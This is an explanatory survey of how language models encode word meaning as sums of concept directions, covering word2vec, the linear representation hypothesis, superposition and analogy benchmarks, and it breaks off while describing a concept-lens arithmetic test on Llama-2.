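# Word Meaning as a Sum of Concept Directions in Language Models, and the Problem of Context

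## Word meanings as vectors, and what context does to them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn each word into a vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Everything a model then does with the word is arithmetic on such lists. Many researchers think a word's vector is a sum of concept directions, where each direction stands for one concept and moving along it means more or less of that concept. The claim that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has a strong form, which covers all concepts, and a weak form, which covers only some, and several groups have defined it mathematically. The standard example is that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

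A word's meaning changes with context, and many words express an attitude as well as a description. "Innocent" and "naive" can describe the same person, but only "innocent" does so kindly. Without these complications, meaning would be easy to measure and edit. The question here is how far a fixed set of concept directions can account for them.

### Words as points in a space

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace word vectors to two ideas from the 1950s. The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales and found three main dimensions of feeling: valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). A word's ratings on these dimensions give its position in a three-dimensional space, where "heartbreak" is at (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). Linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed the distributional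 hypothesis, that words with similar surroundings have similar meanings. For example, someone who has never seen the word "ongchoi" but reads that it is delicious with garlic and good over rice can guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

The simplest way to turn surroundings into numbers is to count them. In a sample of Wikipedia text, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice, which gives the vector (442, 8, 2). For "digital" the same three counts are (5, 1683, 1670), and for "information" (5, 3982, 3325). To compare two such vectors researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

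cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The dot product v · w multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results; |v| is the length of v. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths keeps frequent words, which have larger counts, from looking similar to everything. "Information" and "digital" score 0.996, while "information" and "cherry" score 0.018. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) notes that most working systems use this score as the definition of "semantically similar", and expresses some doubt about whether they should.

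Later methods learn shorter vectors instead of counting. The best known, word2vec, trains a classifier to tell a word's real neighbours from random words ("apricot" goes with "jam", not with "aardvark") and keeps the classifier's weights as the word vectors. These vectors usually have 50 to 1,000 entries, and no single entry has a clear interpretation, so finding a concept in them means looking for a direction that involves many entries.

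A toy space with two interpretable dimensions shows what such a direction could do. The first number measures royalty and the second measures gender, with positive values for male and negative values for female.

| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| king | 5 | 3 |
| queen | 5 | −3 |
| man | 1 | 3 |
| woman | 1 | −3 |

Subtracting man from king gives the difference vector (5 − 1, 3 − 3) = (4, 0). What the two words share cancels, leaving only royalty. Adding this vector to woman gives (1 + 4, −3 + 0) = (5, −3), which is queen. The result is exact because the step from commoner to royal is the same for men and women, so the four words form a parallelogram. Cosine similarity is less informative. It is 0.76 for king and man and 0.47 for king and queen, but a reader can't tell from either number which concept the two words share.

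Learned word vectors have no labelled axes, and analogies between them form only approximate parallelograms. In word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", and "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" gives one close to "Rome", provided that the search for the nearest word excludes the three input words.

### From a fixed vector to one that depends on context

Word2vec gives each word a single vector, regardless of context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with the sentences "I need to go to the bank to withdraw some money" and "The swimmer sat on the river bank." A single vector for "bank" must either represent one of the two senses or blend them, and the blend matches neither. *PolyLM* (2021) dates the recognition of this problem to work by Hinrich Schütze in 1998.

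Modern language models handle context through their architecture, the transformer. A transformer also starts from a fixed vector, the token embedding. (A token is a word or a piece of one; the model Llama-3.1-8B splits "corkscrew" into three.) Each layer of the transformer then mixes in information from the surrounding text, producing a contextual representation. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) uses both fixed and contextual vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, each with 4,096 entries. The vector at layer 0 depends only on the word's identity, while the vector at layer 20 of 32 depends heavily on all the text before the word.

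The mixing is the job of attention. In the simplified version that Jurafsky and Martin give, the output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, for all j ≤ i

The weight αᵢⱼ grows with the dot product of xᵢ and xⱼ, and a function called softmax scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Attention in language models adds three learned matrices, which turn each vector into a query (used to search the other positions), a key (compared with the queries) and a value (the information copied when a key matches a query). A model can therefore learn to find a word by one property and copy a different property from it. Each layer runs many of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel.

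Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

An example with two more invented dimensions, finance and water, shows how this changes the vector for "bank". The embeddings are (2, 2) for "bank", which blends both meanings, (0, 4) for "river" and (4, 0) for "savings". When the model reads just the two words "river bank", the dot products of "bank" with itself and with "river" are both 8, so each word gets a weight of one half. Attention returns ½(2, 2) + ½(0, 4) = (1, 3), and adding this to the running total for "bank", (2, 2), gives (3, 5). The same steps give (5, 3) for "bank" in "savings bank". The cosine similarity between the two uses of "bank" falls from 1 to 0.88.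 After a second layer of the same operation, the vectors are about (3, 13) and (13, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.44.

Most chatbots use models that process text from left to right, so later words cannot affect the vector at an earlier word. In the sentence about withdrawing money, the vector at "bank" therefore cannot reflect "withdraw" or "money". Models such as BERT use context from both directions, so their vector at "bank" can reflect both words.

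Trained models do show the split. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) contrasted the model Phi-2's vectors at "bank" in "The steep bank was" and "The closed bank was", then looked up which vocabulary words each side pointed towards. The steep side gave "slopes", "erosion" and "steep", and the closed side gave "doors", "branch" and "closed". The separation is clear, but the adjectives themselves appear in the lists, so some of the difference between the vectors may be a copy of the neighbouring word and not a change in what "bank" means. Elhage and colleagues give a general reason to expect such copying, since they believe that part of the residual stream at one token is often reserved for information about other tokens.

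Context does not fully remove the mix of senses in a word's embedding. *ICA Lens* (2026) followed four uses of "bank" in one paragraph, two financial and two riverside, through the small model GPT-2. All four start from the same embedding. By layer 8, one of the riverside uses has a strong component that the study labels "Water", but both riverside uses still contain one labelled "Financial". *PolyLM* had argued that contextual models inherit the conflation of senses in word embeddings because they are still built on top of them.

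The running total in a transformer is a sum of layer outputs, but this does not imply that the model represents meaning additively, because nothing in the design makes each output stand for one concept. Each output also depends on the text so far, through attention weights that change from sentence to sentence and through a nonlinear network in each layer. The architecture makes it easy for a model to store concepts as directions that add, but whether training leads it to do so is an empirical question.

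### Three claims that go by one name

Researchers often ask whether meaning in language models is "compositional". *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that the term often has a distinct meaning in each field that uses it. In discussions of word vectors, it combines three claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

One idea is that a word's meaning is a sum of concepts. Linguists in the mid-twentieth century wrote "hen" as +female, +chicken, +adult, and "rooster" as -female, +chicken, +adult. The toy space of kings and queens applies the same idea but uses numbers instead of signs.

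Another claim is that a phrase's meaning is a function of its words' meanings and of the way grammar joins them. That function need not be addition, and there is good reason to want a different one, because adding up the word vectors gives "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Gaul conquered Caesar" the same total. The German logician Gottlob Frege took "conquered" to refer to a function that takes two objects and returns true or false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) explains. His account does not treat the meaning of "conquered" itself as a sum.

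The remaining claim is that a concept contributes the same thing in every context. Suppose "king" is royalty plus maleness in history texts and a sum that also includes royalty in chess texts, but the direction for royalty differs between the two. Addition would then work within each kind of text, but a royalty direction taken from the history texts would be wrong for the chess texts. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that whether thought is compositional is independent of whether its parts contribute the same thing wherever they occur.

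Two principles that philosophers associate with Frege help to keep these claims apart. According to the principle of compositionality, which Frege never stated in quite this form, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts together determine the meaning of the whole. According to his context principle, from *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), one should ask for the meaning of a word only in the context of a sentence. The principles conflict if each is a claim about whether word meaning or sentence meaning comes first, but both can be true if they are only claims about which meanings determine which. The meaning of "conquered" may depend on all the sentences that contain it, while the meaning of each of those sentences depends on its words.

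*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) stresses that the principle of compositionality puts no restriction on the function that combines the meanings of the parts, so a sum would qualify, and so would a large neural network. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, the principle does exclude a sentence meaning that depends *directly* on the speaker's intentions or on what people said earlier. Context may still affect what a sentence says through its words. "I conquered Gaul" has one standing meaning in English, but Caesar and Cicero would say different things with it, because "I" refers to a different man each time. In the debate over contextualism, philosophers dispute how much further such effects reach. They can easily handle "bank" by treating it as two words with the same spelling, so it is a problem only for a system that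 has to give each spelling a single vector.

Word2vec uses an idea related to the context principle. Its "context" for a word is all the passages where the word occurs, which it combines into one fixed vector. Distinguishing the two senses of "bank" requires the context of a single occurrence, and only the contextual representation changes with that.

Researchers test these claims on actual models with three operations besides plain arithmetic. Probing means training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's internal vectors. Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal state while it runs to change what it does. Erasure means removing one or more directions from a representation so that no linear probe can detect the concept in it.

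We need evidence on three questions. The first is whether adding concept directions together gives the vector of the word or phrase that combines those concepts. The second is whether subtracting a direction, such as the one for "male", removes only that concept or also removes other parts of the meaning. The third is whether a direction found in some sentences stands for the same concept in others.

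## Mathematical arguments for additive meaning

Word2vec learns its vectors only by predicting which words appear near each other, and it receives no information about royalty or gender. Several groups have tried to prove that this training produces additive structure, and others have since tried to extend the proofs to language models.

### Ratios of co-occurrence

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict:

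PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the probability that the words w and c appear together within a short window of text, and p(w) and p(c) are their separate probabilities. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for when it is the target and one for when it is part of another word's context. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that the best possible solution to its training task satisfies

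w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

where k is the number of random words that the classifier sees for each real neighbour. In practice this holds only approximately, because a few hundred entries per word can't reproduce a statistic for every pair of words in the language.

Suppose that it held exactly. Subtracting the equation for "man" from the equation for "king" cancels both log k and p(c), which leaves

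(king − man) · c = log [ p(c | king) / p(c | man) ]

where p(c | king) is the probability that a word near "king" is c. The difference vector therefore records, for every context word, how much more common it is near "king" than near "man". The analogy is exact if "queen" minus "woman" is the same vector, and this requires that for every context word c

p(c | king) / p(c | man) = p(c | queen) / p(c | woman)

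The paper that introduced GloVe, an alternative to word2vec, had conjectured this condition. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved for word2vec that the analogy is exact if and only if the condition holds. The proof assumes that the equation for w · c is exact and that no direction in the space is at right angles to all the context vectors.

Some invented numbers show what the condition demands. They count how often three context words occur per 10,000 words near each of the four.

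| Context word | man | king | woman | queen | king / man | queen / woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| beard | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratios match in every row, although "beard" is three times as common near the male words. Suppose that a tenth of all uses of "queen" are about bees, and that near those uses "hive" occurs 191 times per 10,000 words while "throne" and "beard" never occur. The averages for "queen" become 36 for "throne", 0.9 for "beard" and 20 for "hive". The ratio of "queen" to "woman" for "hive" is now 20 instead of 1. The product of "queen" minus "woman" with the context vector for "hive" is therefore log 20, or about 3, while the product for "king" minus "man" is still 0.

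The analogy fails in this example, even though nothing about monarchs has changed, because p(c | queen) averages over all uses of the word, including those unrelated to the analogy. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the same problem with "open is to closed as high is to low", which makes intuitive sense but involves four words that each have many senses.

They also give a test that involves only the four words of the analogy and uses a shifted version of PMI, csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y). Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as csPMI rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so csPMI must be the same for king–queen as for man–woman, and the same for king–man as for queen–woman. The four word vectors must also lie in one plane. These conditions are necessary but not quite sufficient geometrically, because a four-sided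 figure whose sides cross can meet them. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (4, 0) and (3, 1), taken in order, have equal opposite sides, but the step from the first to the second, (1, 1), differs from the step from the fourth to the third, (1, −1).

The csPMI test also depends on the strong assumption that each word's two vectors are the same up to a common scale. Allen and Hospedales (2019) had objected in *Analogies Explained* to earlier proofs that equate the two vectors, because the PMI tables of typical text don't have the mathematical form this requires. The ratio condition doesn't need this assumption. Still, csPMI has some predictive value. Across 14 types of analogy, word arithmetic was more accurate for the types whose pairs had more uniform csPMI, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the variance of csPMI.

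### Two sources of error

In real text the ratios never match exactly. Allen and Hospedales split the mismatch into parts, starting from the idea of a paraphrase. "King" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words around "king" have the same distribution as the words around places where "man" and "royal" appear together. In that case the vector for "king" is roughly the sum of the other two, with two kinds of error:

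- Paraphrase error is log [ p(c | king) / p(c | man, royal) ], which is zero for every c if the paraphrase is perfect.
- Dependence error arises because adding PMI values amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is correct only for independent events. "Man" and "royal" may attract or repel each other, both in general and near a particular context word.

The analogy compares the pairs {queen, man} and {king, woman}. Each pair has its own dependence error, and the two errors have opposite signs, so they cancel if "queen" and "man" depend on each other about as much as "king" and "woman" do. The sum of "man" and "royal" involves only one pair, so its error remains. In word2vec, the constant log k also cancels in the analogy but stays in the sum. A model could therefore do well on analogies even if its word vectors add up badly, so analogies are weak evidence on whether adding the vectors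 of two concepts gives the vector of their combination.

A good match also does not prove a paraphrase, because the errors can happen to cancel or can lie in directions that disappear when the full table of PMI values is compressed into short vectors.

### Attributes that act independently

None of this explains why the ratios in real text should nearly match. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the match from a model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and male. Each attribute multiplies the probability of a context word by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. The "beard" row above fits this pattern, since the count is 2 for "woman", and being male triples it while being royal halves it. In this model the ratio condition holds exactly, because going from "man" to "king" and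 from "woman" to "queen" changes only the royalty factor.

Logarithms turn this product into a sum with one term per attribute. Vectors that reproduce the PMI table are therefore a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute, as in the toy space of kings and queens. If the vectors reproduce the raw ratios p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) without the logarithm, combinations such as "royal and male" get their own directions as the number of entries grows, and the parallelograms break down. This would explain why taking logarithms also improves word arithmetic on vectors from Wikipedia.

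The additive structure survives noise and missing data. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the possible words and added noise, and the analogies still worked well. With Wikipedia data, they deleted the co-occurrence counts for all pairs that exemplify a relation, such as king–queen and man–woman for gender, and accuracy barely fell. The gender direction must therefore come mostly from the other words that surround these pairs.

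Still, the model obtains additive vectors by assuming that attributes already contribute additively to the logarithms of the word statistics. Real text has exceptions to this assumption. For example, "dowager" is presumably far more common near "queen" than the separate contributions of royalty and femaleness would predict, and their sum cannot account for the excess. Korchinski and colleagues list words with several senses, such as "bank", among the things their model leaves out.

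### Proofs about language models

A language model's final step resembles word2vec's formula. At the last layer the model has a contextual representation λ(x) of the text x so far. It also has one fixed vector γ(y), the unembedding vector, for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), and it follows that

log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

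Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, build on this equation. They define a concept through counterfactual pairs, words that differ only in that concept, such as king–queen and man–woman for gender. The concept has a direction if the difference vectors of all its pairs are positive multiples of one vector. This condition is weaker than requiring the pairs to form parallelograms, because the differences may have different lengths.

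If such a direction exists, the equation above makes it a probe, because its product with λ(x) gives the log odds of "queen" against "king", up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues also prove that a matching vector in the space of contexts can be used to steer the model. Adding it to λ(x) raises the odds of the female word without affecting any concept that can vary independently of gender. They call such concepts causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because each combination has a word ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"), but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

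The probe and the steering vector are generally different vectors, and comparing them by angle is unreliable. If we multiply the first entry of every unembedding vector by 10 and divide the first entry of every λ(x) by 10, their dot products stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But two concept directions that were at right angles, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Nothing in training favors one version over the other, so ordinary cosine similarity between concept directions has no guaranteed meaning.

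Park and colleagues respond by choosing a different way to measure angles, the causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They estimate it as

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) describes how the entries of the unembedding vectors vary together across the vocabulary, and its inverse undoes any stretching. Under this measure a concept's probe and its steering vector coincide. The estimate assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Even then a whole family of inner products qualifies, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing among them.

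"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2, including verb tense, plurals, gender and translation. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were also nearly at right angles. With the text "Long live the", adding more and more of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

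The right angles are the weakest part of this evidence. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports an objection by Golechha and colleagues that even random concepts look nearly orthogonal in so many dimensions, and that the rescaling in the causal inner product can produce the same effect without any causal separability. The exceptions are more informative, because related concepts, such as the various verb forms, were clearly not at right angles, and chance would not produce that grouping. The objection also does not affect the evidence from the alignment of pairs within a concept or from the steering result.

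Park and colleagues show what follows if concept directions exist. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to prove that training produces these directions. In their model, a text determines some yes-or-no concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next word may be "king" or "queen".

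Their first theorem resembles the ratio condition. If the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, then the difference vectors for gender are parallel, at least within the part of the space that such contexts span. This condition holds when concepts are independent, but it is a strong assumption for English, where "the nurse" and "the general" both leave gender open but have quite different odds.

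A second theorem does not need this requirement. It applies to gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its error. Once a text has established that the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" should be almost zero, so the product of λ(x) with γ(queen) − γ(king) has to keep growing during training. If the context vectors stay fixed, the difference vector gradually turns towards the direction that best separates female contexts from male ones. That direction is the same for "man" and "woman" as for "king" and "queen", so all the gender difference vectors end up parallel.

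The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, with only two context vectors per concept. In simulations of the fuller model with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for a concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more, even though the concepts depended on each other in random ways. In LLaMA-2, the difference between the vectors for French and Spanish passages aligned more with the French–Spanish word direction than with unrelated ones, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations.

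Both sets of theorems assume that no word has more than one meaning, which excludes words like "bank". Park and colleagues assume that the output word determines the value of every concept, and Jiang and colleagues assume that each combination of concepts has its own word.

The proofs also cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress. The formula exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) applies to the vector that the model multiplies directly with the unembedding vectors. A vector from layer 15 of a 32-layer model first goes through 17 more layers of attention and nonlinear processing, and the proofs do not constrain it. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest concept directions in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this gap between theory and experiment as an open problem. Even at the last layer, the vector at "bank" is used to predict the word after "bank", so a theorem about it concerns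 that prediction and only indirectly what "bank" means.

### More concepts than dimensions

For the middle layers, researchers usually assume an additive form instead of deriving it. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed that an activation, the vector h at some layer, is

h = b + Σ xᵢ Wᵢ

where b is a constant vector (the bias), each Wᵢ is the direction of one feature, and xᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current text. "Feature" is the usual word for a concept or property as the model represents it. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, and a language model surely needs more concepts than that. The proposal, known as superposition, is that the model uses many more directions that are nearly at right angles and tolerates some interference between them.

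Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study how many dimensions a model needs to store m features when at most k of them are active in any one text. They separate the claim that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions from the claim that a linear probe can recover each feature's strength from it. If the model may use any method to recover the strengths, older results show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. If every probe must be linear and accurate to within a fixed error, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

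The k² log m figure comes from assigning each feature a random direction. With about k² log m / ε² dimensions, any two of these directions are likely to overlap by less than ε/k, so the k active features together disturb a probe by less than ε. Squaring the number of features only doubles the dimensions required, while doubling the number active at once quadruples them.

Limited space therefore doesn't rule out a very large number of concept directions, as long as each text uses few of them. The theorem doesn't establish whether trained models store concepts this way.

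### What kind of thing a direction is

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers use the word "direction" for different mathematical objects:

- A displacement is the difference between two representations, such as "queen" minus "king", and can be added to a third.
- A readout is the list of weights in a linear probe. Its product with a representation gives a number.
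- A dictionary element is one of the Wᵢ in the superposition formula, and its role depends on its coefficient and on the other elements in the sum.

Directions, readouts and activations are all lists of d numbers, so it is easy to use one in place of another. This can cause mistakes, as in an example adapted from Garg and colleagues. Suppose the feature "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1), so a text about a happy cat gives their sum, (2, 1). The readout (1, −1) detects cats perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy". But (1, −1) is two times "cat" minus one times "happy", so adding it to an activation to strengthen "cat" also makes the text less happy.

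Changes of coordinates also affect displacements and readouts differently. If the first entry of every activation grows tenfold, the displacement (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while the readout (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to produce the same outputs. Yao and colleagues prove that no general method can convert one into the other without first choosing an inner product, as Park and colleagues did. Dictionary elements have a further ambiguity because different dictionaries can produce the same sum. For example, the vector (2, 1) is one "cat" plus one "happy", but also 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). Preferring sums with few active elements reduces this ambiguity but generally doesn't remove it.

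Yao and colleagues conclude from this that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that anyone who makes such a claim should say which representations count as equivalent. A claim that two differences are parallel still holds after any invertible linear change of coordinates. A claim about cosine similarity still holds only after changes that preserve angles, such as rotations and uniform scaling, and a claim about lengths can fail even after uniform scaling. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model has one particular set of numbers, so its angles are facts about that model. But they reply that anyone who draws a more general conclusion must show that the angles stay the same across training runs.

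The distinction matters for word meaning because detecting a concept is easily confused with subtracting it. Detecting "male" in the vector for "king" takes a readout, but subtracting it takes a displacement, so a probe that detects "male" does not show what the subtraction would remove.

### Making the hypothesis testable

The strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, is easy to refute. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists several counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, which covers only some concepts, is hard to refute because a defender can reply that any concept found to lack a direction isn't one the hypothesis covers. This matters because much research now relies on the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and many of them treat the hypothesis as a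 justification for using linear methods.

They propose that a claim is testable only if it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. It should also specify whether it means that a linear probe can recover the feature to within a stated error, or that the model uses the feature, so that changing the feature changes the output accordingly. Small differences in the choice of feature can reverse the result. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes could tell whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell whether the piece belonged to the player to move or the opponent with 99% accuracy.

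Stated this precisely, the hypothesis becomes thousands of small ones, and confirming one gives little reason to expect the next to hold unless someone can explain why directions form where they do. The survey mentions one possible explanation, from work by Merullo and colleagues, which again involves co-occurrence. Relations whose words often appear together in the training text, such as country and capital, tend to be linear in the models they studied, while less frequent ones, such as company and chief executive, tend not to be.

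## Tests that add and subtract word vectors

If a relation such as country and capital has its own direction, then subtracting one country's vector from its capital's and adding the difference to another country's vector should give that country's capital. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that each relation has a characteristic difference vector in an early neural language model. Researchers have since tested the claim by adding and subtracting vectors, first with fixed word vectors and more recently inside language models.

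### The analogy test

The paper that introduced word2vec, by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, turned the idea into a benchmark. A typical question is which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". The test has four steps:

1. Take two pairs with the same relation, big–biggest and small–smallest, and hide the last word.
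2. Compute "biggest" minus "big" plus "small".
3. Find the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, ignoring the three input words.
4. Count the answer as correct only if it is exactly "smallest". Even a synonym counts as a mistake.

The benchmark covers 14 relations. Five concern meaning, such as capitals, currencies and male–female pairs, and nine concern grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. Combining the word pairs within each relation gives 19,544 questions. One version of word2vec answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions correctly, even though it had to choose each answer from a vocabulary of 82,000 words.

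The rule in step 3 can make an answer count as correct even when the added step points in the wrong direction. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space "apple" is at (10, 0), "apples" is at (9, 3) and "cider" is at (5, 8), and that the step from "car" to "cars" is (1, −1). Adding this step to "apple" gives (11, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.996 with "apple", 0.92 with "apples" and 0.45 with "cider". The nearest word is "apple", which is wrong, but the rule removes it, so the test picks "apples" and counts the answer as correct. The true step from "apple" to "apples" is (−1, 3), which points almost the opposite way from (1, −1). The test gave the right answer only because "apples" was already the closest other word to "apple".

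Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found a similar pattern in real vectors. Without the rule, the nearest word was the third input ("apple" in the example) in 93% of cases and the second input in another 5%. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the third word and ignoring the other two was right 70% of the time, and moving in the *opposite* direction from the difference vector was still right 45% of the time.

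The difference vector does improve accuracy. Across all relations, the full method scored 60% in one of Linzen's word spaces, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour alone and 31% for adding the second and third words without subtracting the first. But a consistent difference should also work in reverse, and accuracy for US cities and their states fell from 69% to 17% when Linzen reversed the direction. This may be because many cities share a state, but that doesn't explain why accuracy for well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%.

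Linzen acknowledges that a person solving an analogy would also rule out the three given words, but he argues that researchers had credited the geometry of the space with success that comes partly from this rule. In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) likewise found that the method depends on how similar the vectors already are, and they argued against using analogies as a benchmark.

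### A broader benchmark

The choice of relations also inflated the early scores. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) pointed out in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* that capitals made up more than half of the meaning questions in the 2013 test. They built a larger benchmark, BATS, with 40 relations, 50 word pairs for each and 99,200 questions. A GloVe model they trained on their own text scored 80.4% on the 2013 test, above the 75% reported in the original GloVe paper, but 28.5% on BATS.

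A second model, built from co-occurrence counts, reached 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 3% on animals and their sounds (dog–bark) and 0% on animals and their shelters (fox–den), members and groups (player–team), and words ending in "-less" (life–lifeless). It reached only 25% even on male–female pairs such as actor–actress. A typical mistake was to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to" with "potatoes" instead of "brown".

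A low score could mean that the regularity is missing or that the test is bad at finding it. To separate the two, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, took the score apart. Let b be the start word, b\* the right answer, oₐ the difference vector from the example pair and o_b the true difference, b\* − b. The score of the right answer is proportional to

(b + oₐ) · b\* = b · b\* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b

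Only the middle term compares the two differences. The first term measures how close the answer is to the start word, and in word2vec it is the largest of the three.

This algebra also explains why the start word usually scores highest when the rule allows it as an answer. If the word vectors have length 1 and the two differences are equally long, the right answer outscores the start word only if the cosine similarity of the differences exceeds 0.5. In word2vec, this similarity averages about 0.30 for inflections such as plurals and 0.03 for dictionary relations such as synonyms. The average for random word pairs is 0, so inflections do share a direction, but it is too weak to pass the test unless the start word is excluded.

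Even a common direction can mislead. If country names lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the step from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared true pairs with shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true differences are more alike than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For word2vec on BATS they found:

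| Relation type | Example | Accuracy, input words barred | Accuracy, input words allowed | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student–students | 69% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Word formation | life–lifeless | 16% | 0.5% | 0.68 |
| World knowledge | Athens–Greece | 20% | 20% | 0.56 |
| Dictionary relations | sofa–couch | 6% | 0.6% | 0.54 |

World knowledge probably avoids the drop because many of its pairs share an answer. For example, Bolivia and Peru both go with "Spanish", so barring the input words also bars the right answer. Its low consistency is more informative. The direction from countries to capitals mostly separates the two classes of word and carries little information about which capital belongs to which country. Adding it to "France" moves the result towards capitals in general, and "Paris" comes out closest largely because it was already near "France". There may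 well be a good direction for "capital city", but the high scores on capitals are weak evidence of one for "capital of".

The token embeddings of two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, follow the same broad pattern. Consistency for inflections was 0.82 in BERT and 0.65 in GPT-2, but for dictionary relations it was only 0.52 and 0.51.

### Arithmetic inside a language model

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since current models build contextual representations on top of their token embeddings. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, applied the test to Llama-2-7b, a 2023 language model. They suspected that its internal vectors contain so much besides meaning, such as spelling and rhyme, that arithmetic on the whole vectors fails.

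Their method relies on two kinds of attention head that they had identified earlier. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads copy its exact tokens. A head's value matrix V and output matrix O together determine what the head copies, so multiplying a vector by OV extracts the information that this head would pass on. Feucht and colleagues added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads to get a single matrix L, the "concept lens". The test then runs as follows:

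1. Give the model each word after the same opening, as in "She travelled to Athens", and take the vector at the word's last token in some layer.
2. Multiply each vector by L.
3. Compute L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) and check whether L(Beijing) is the nearest of all the words in the task.

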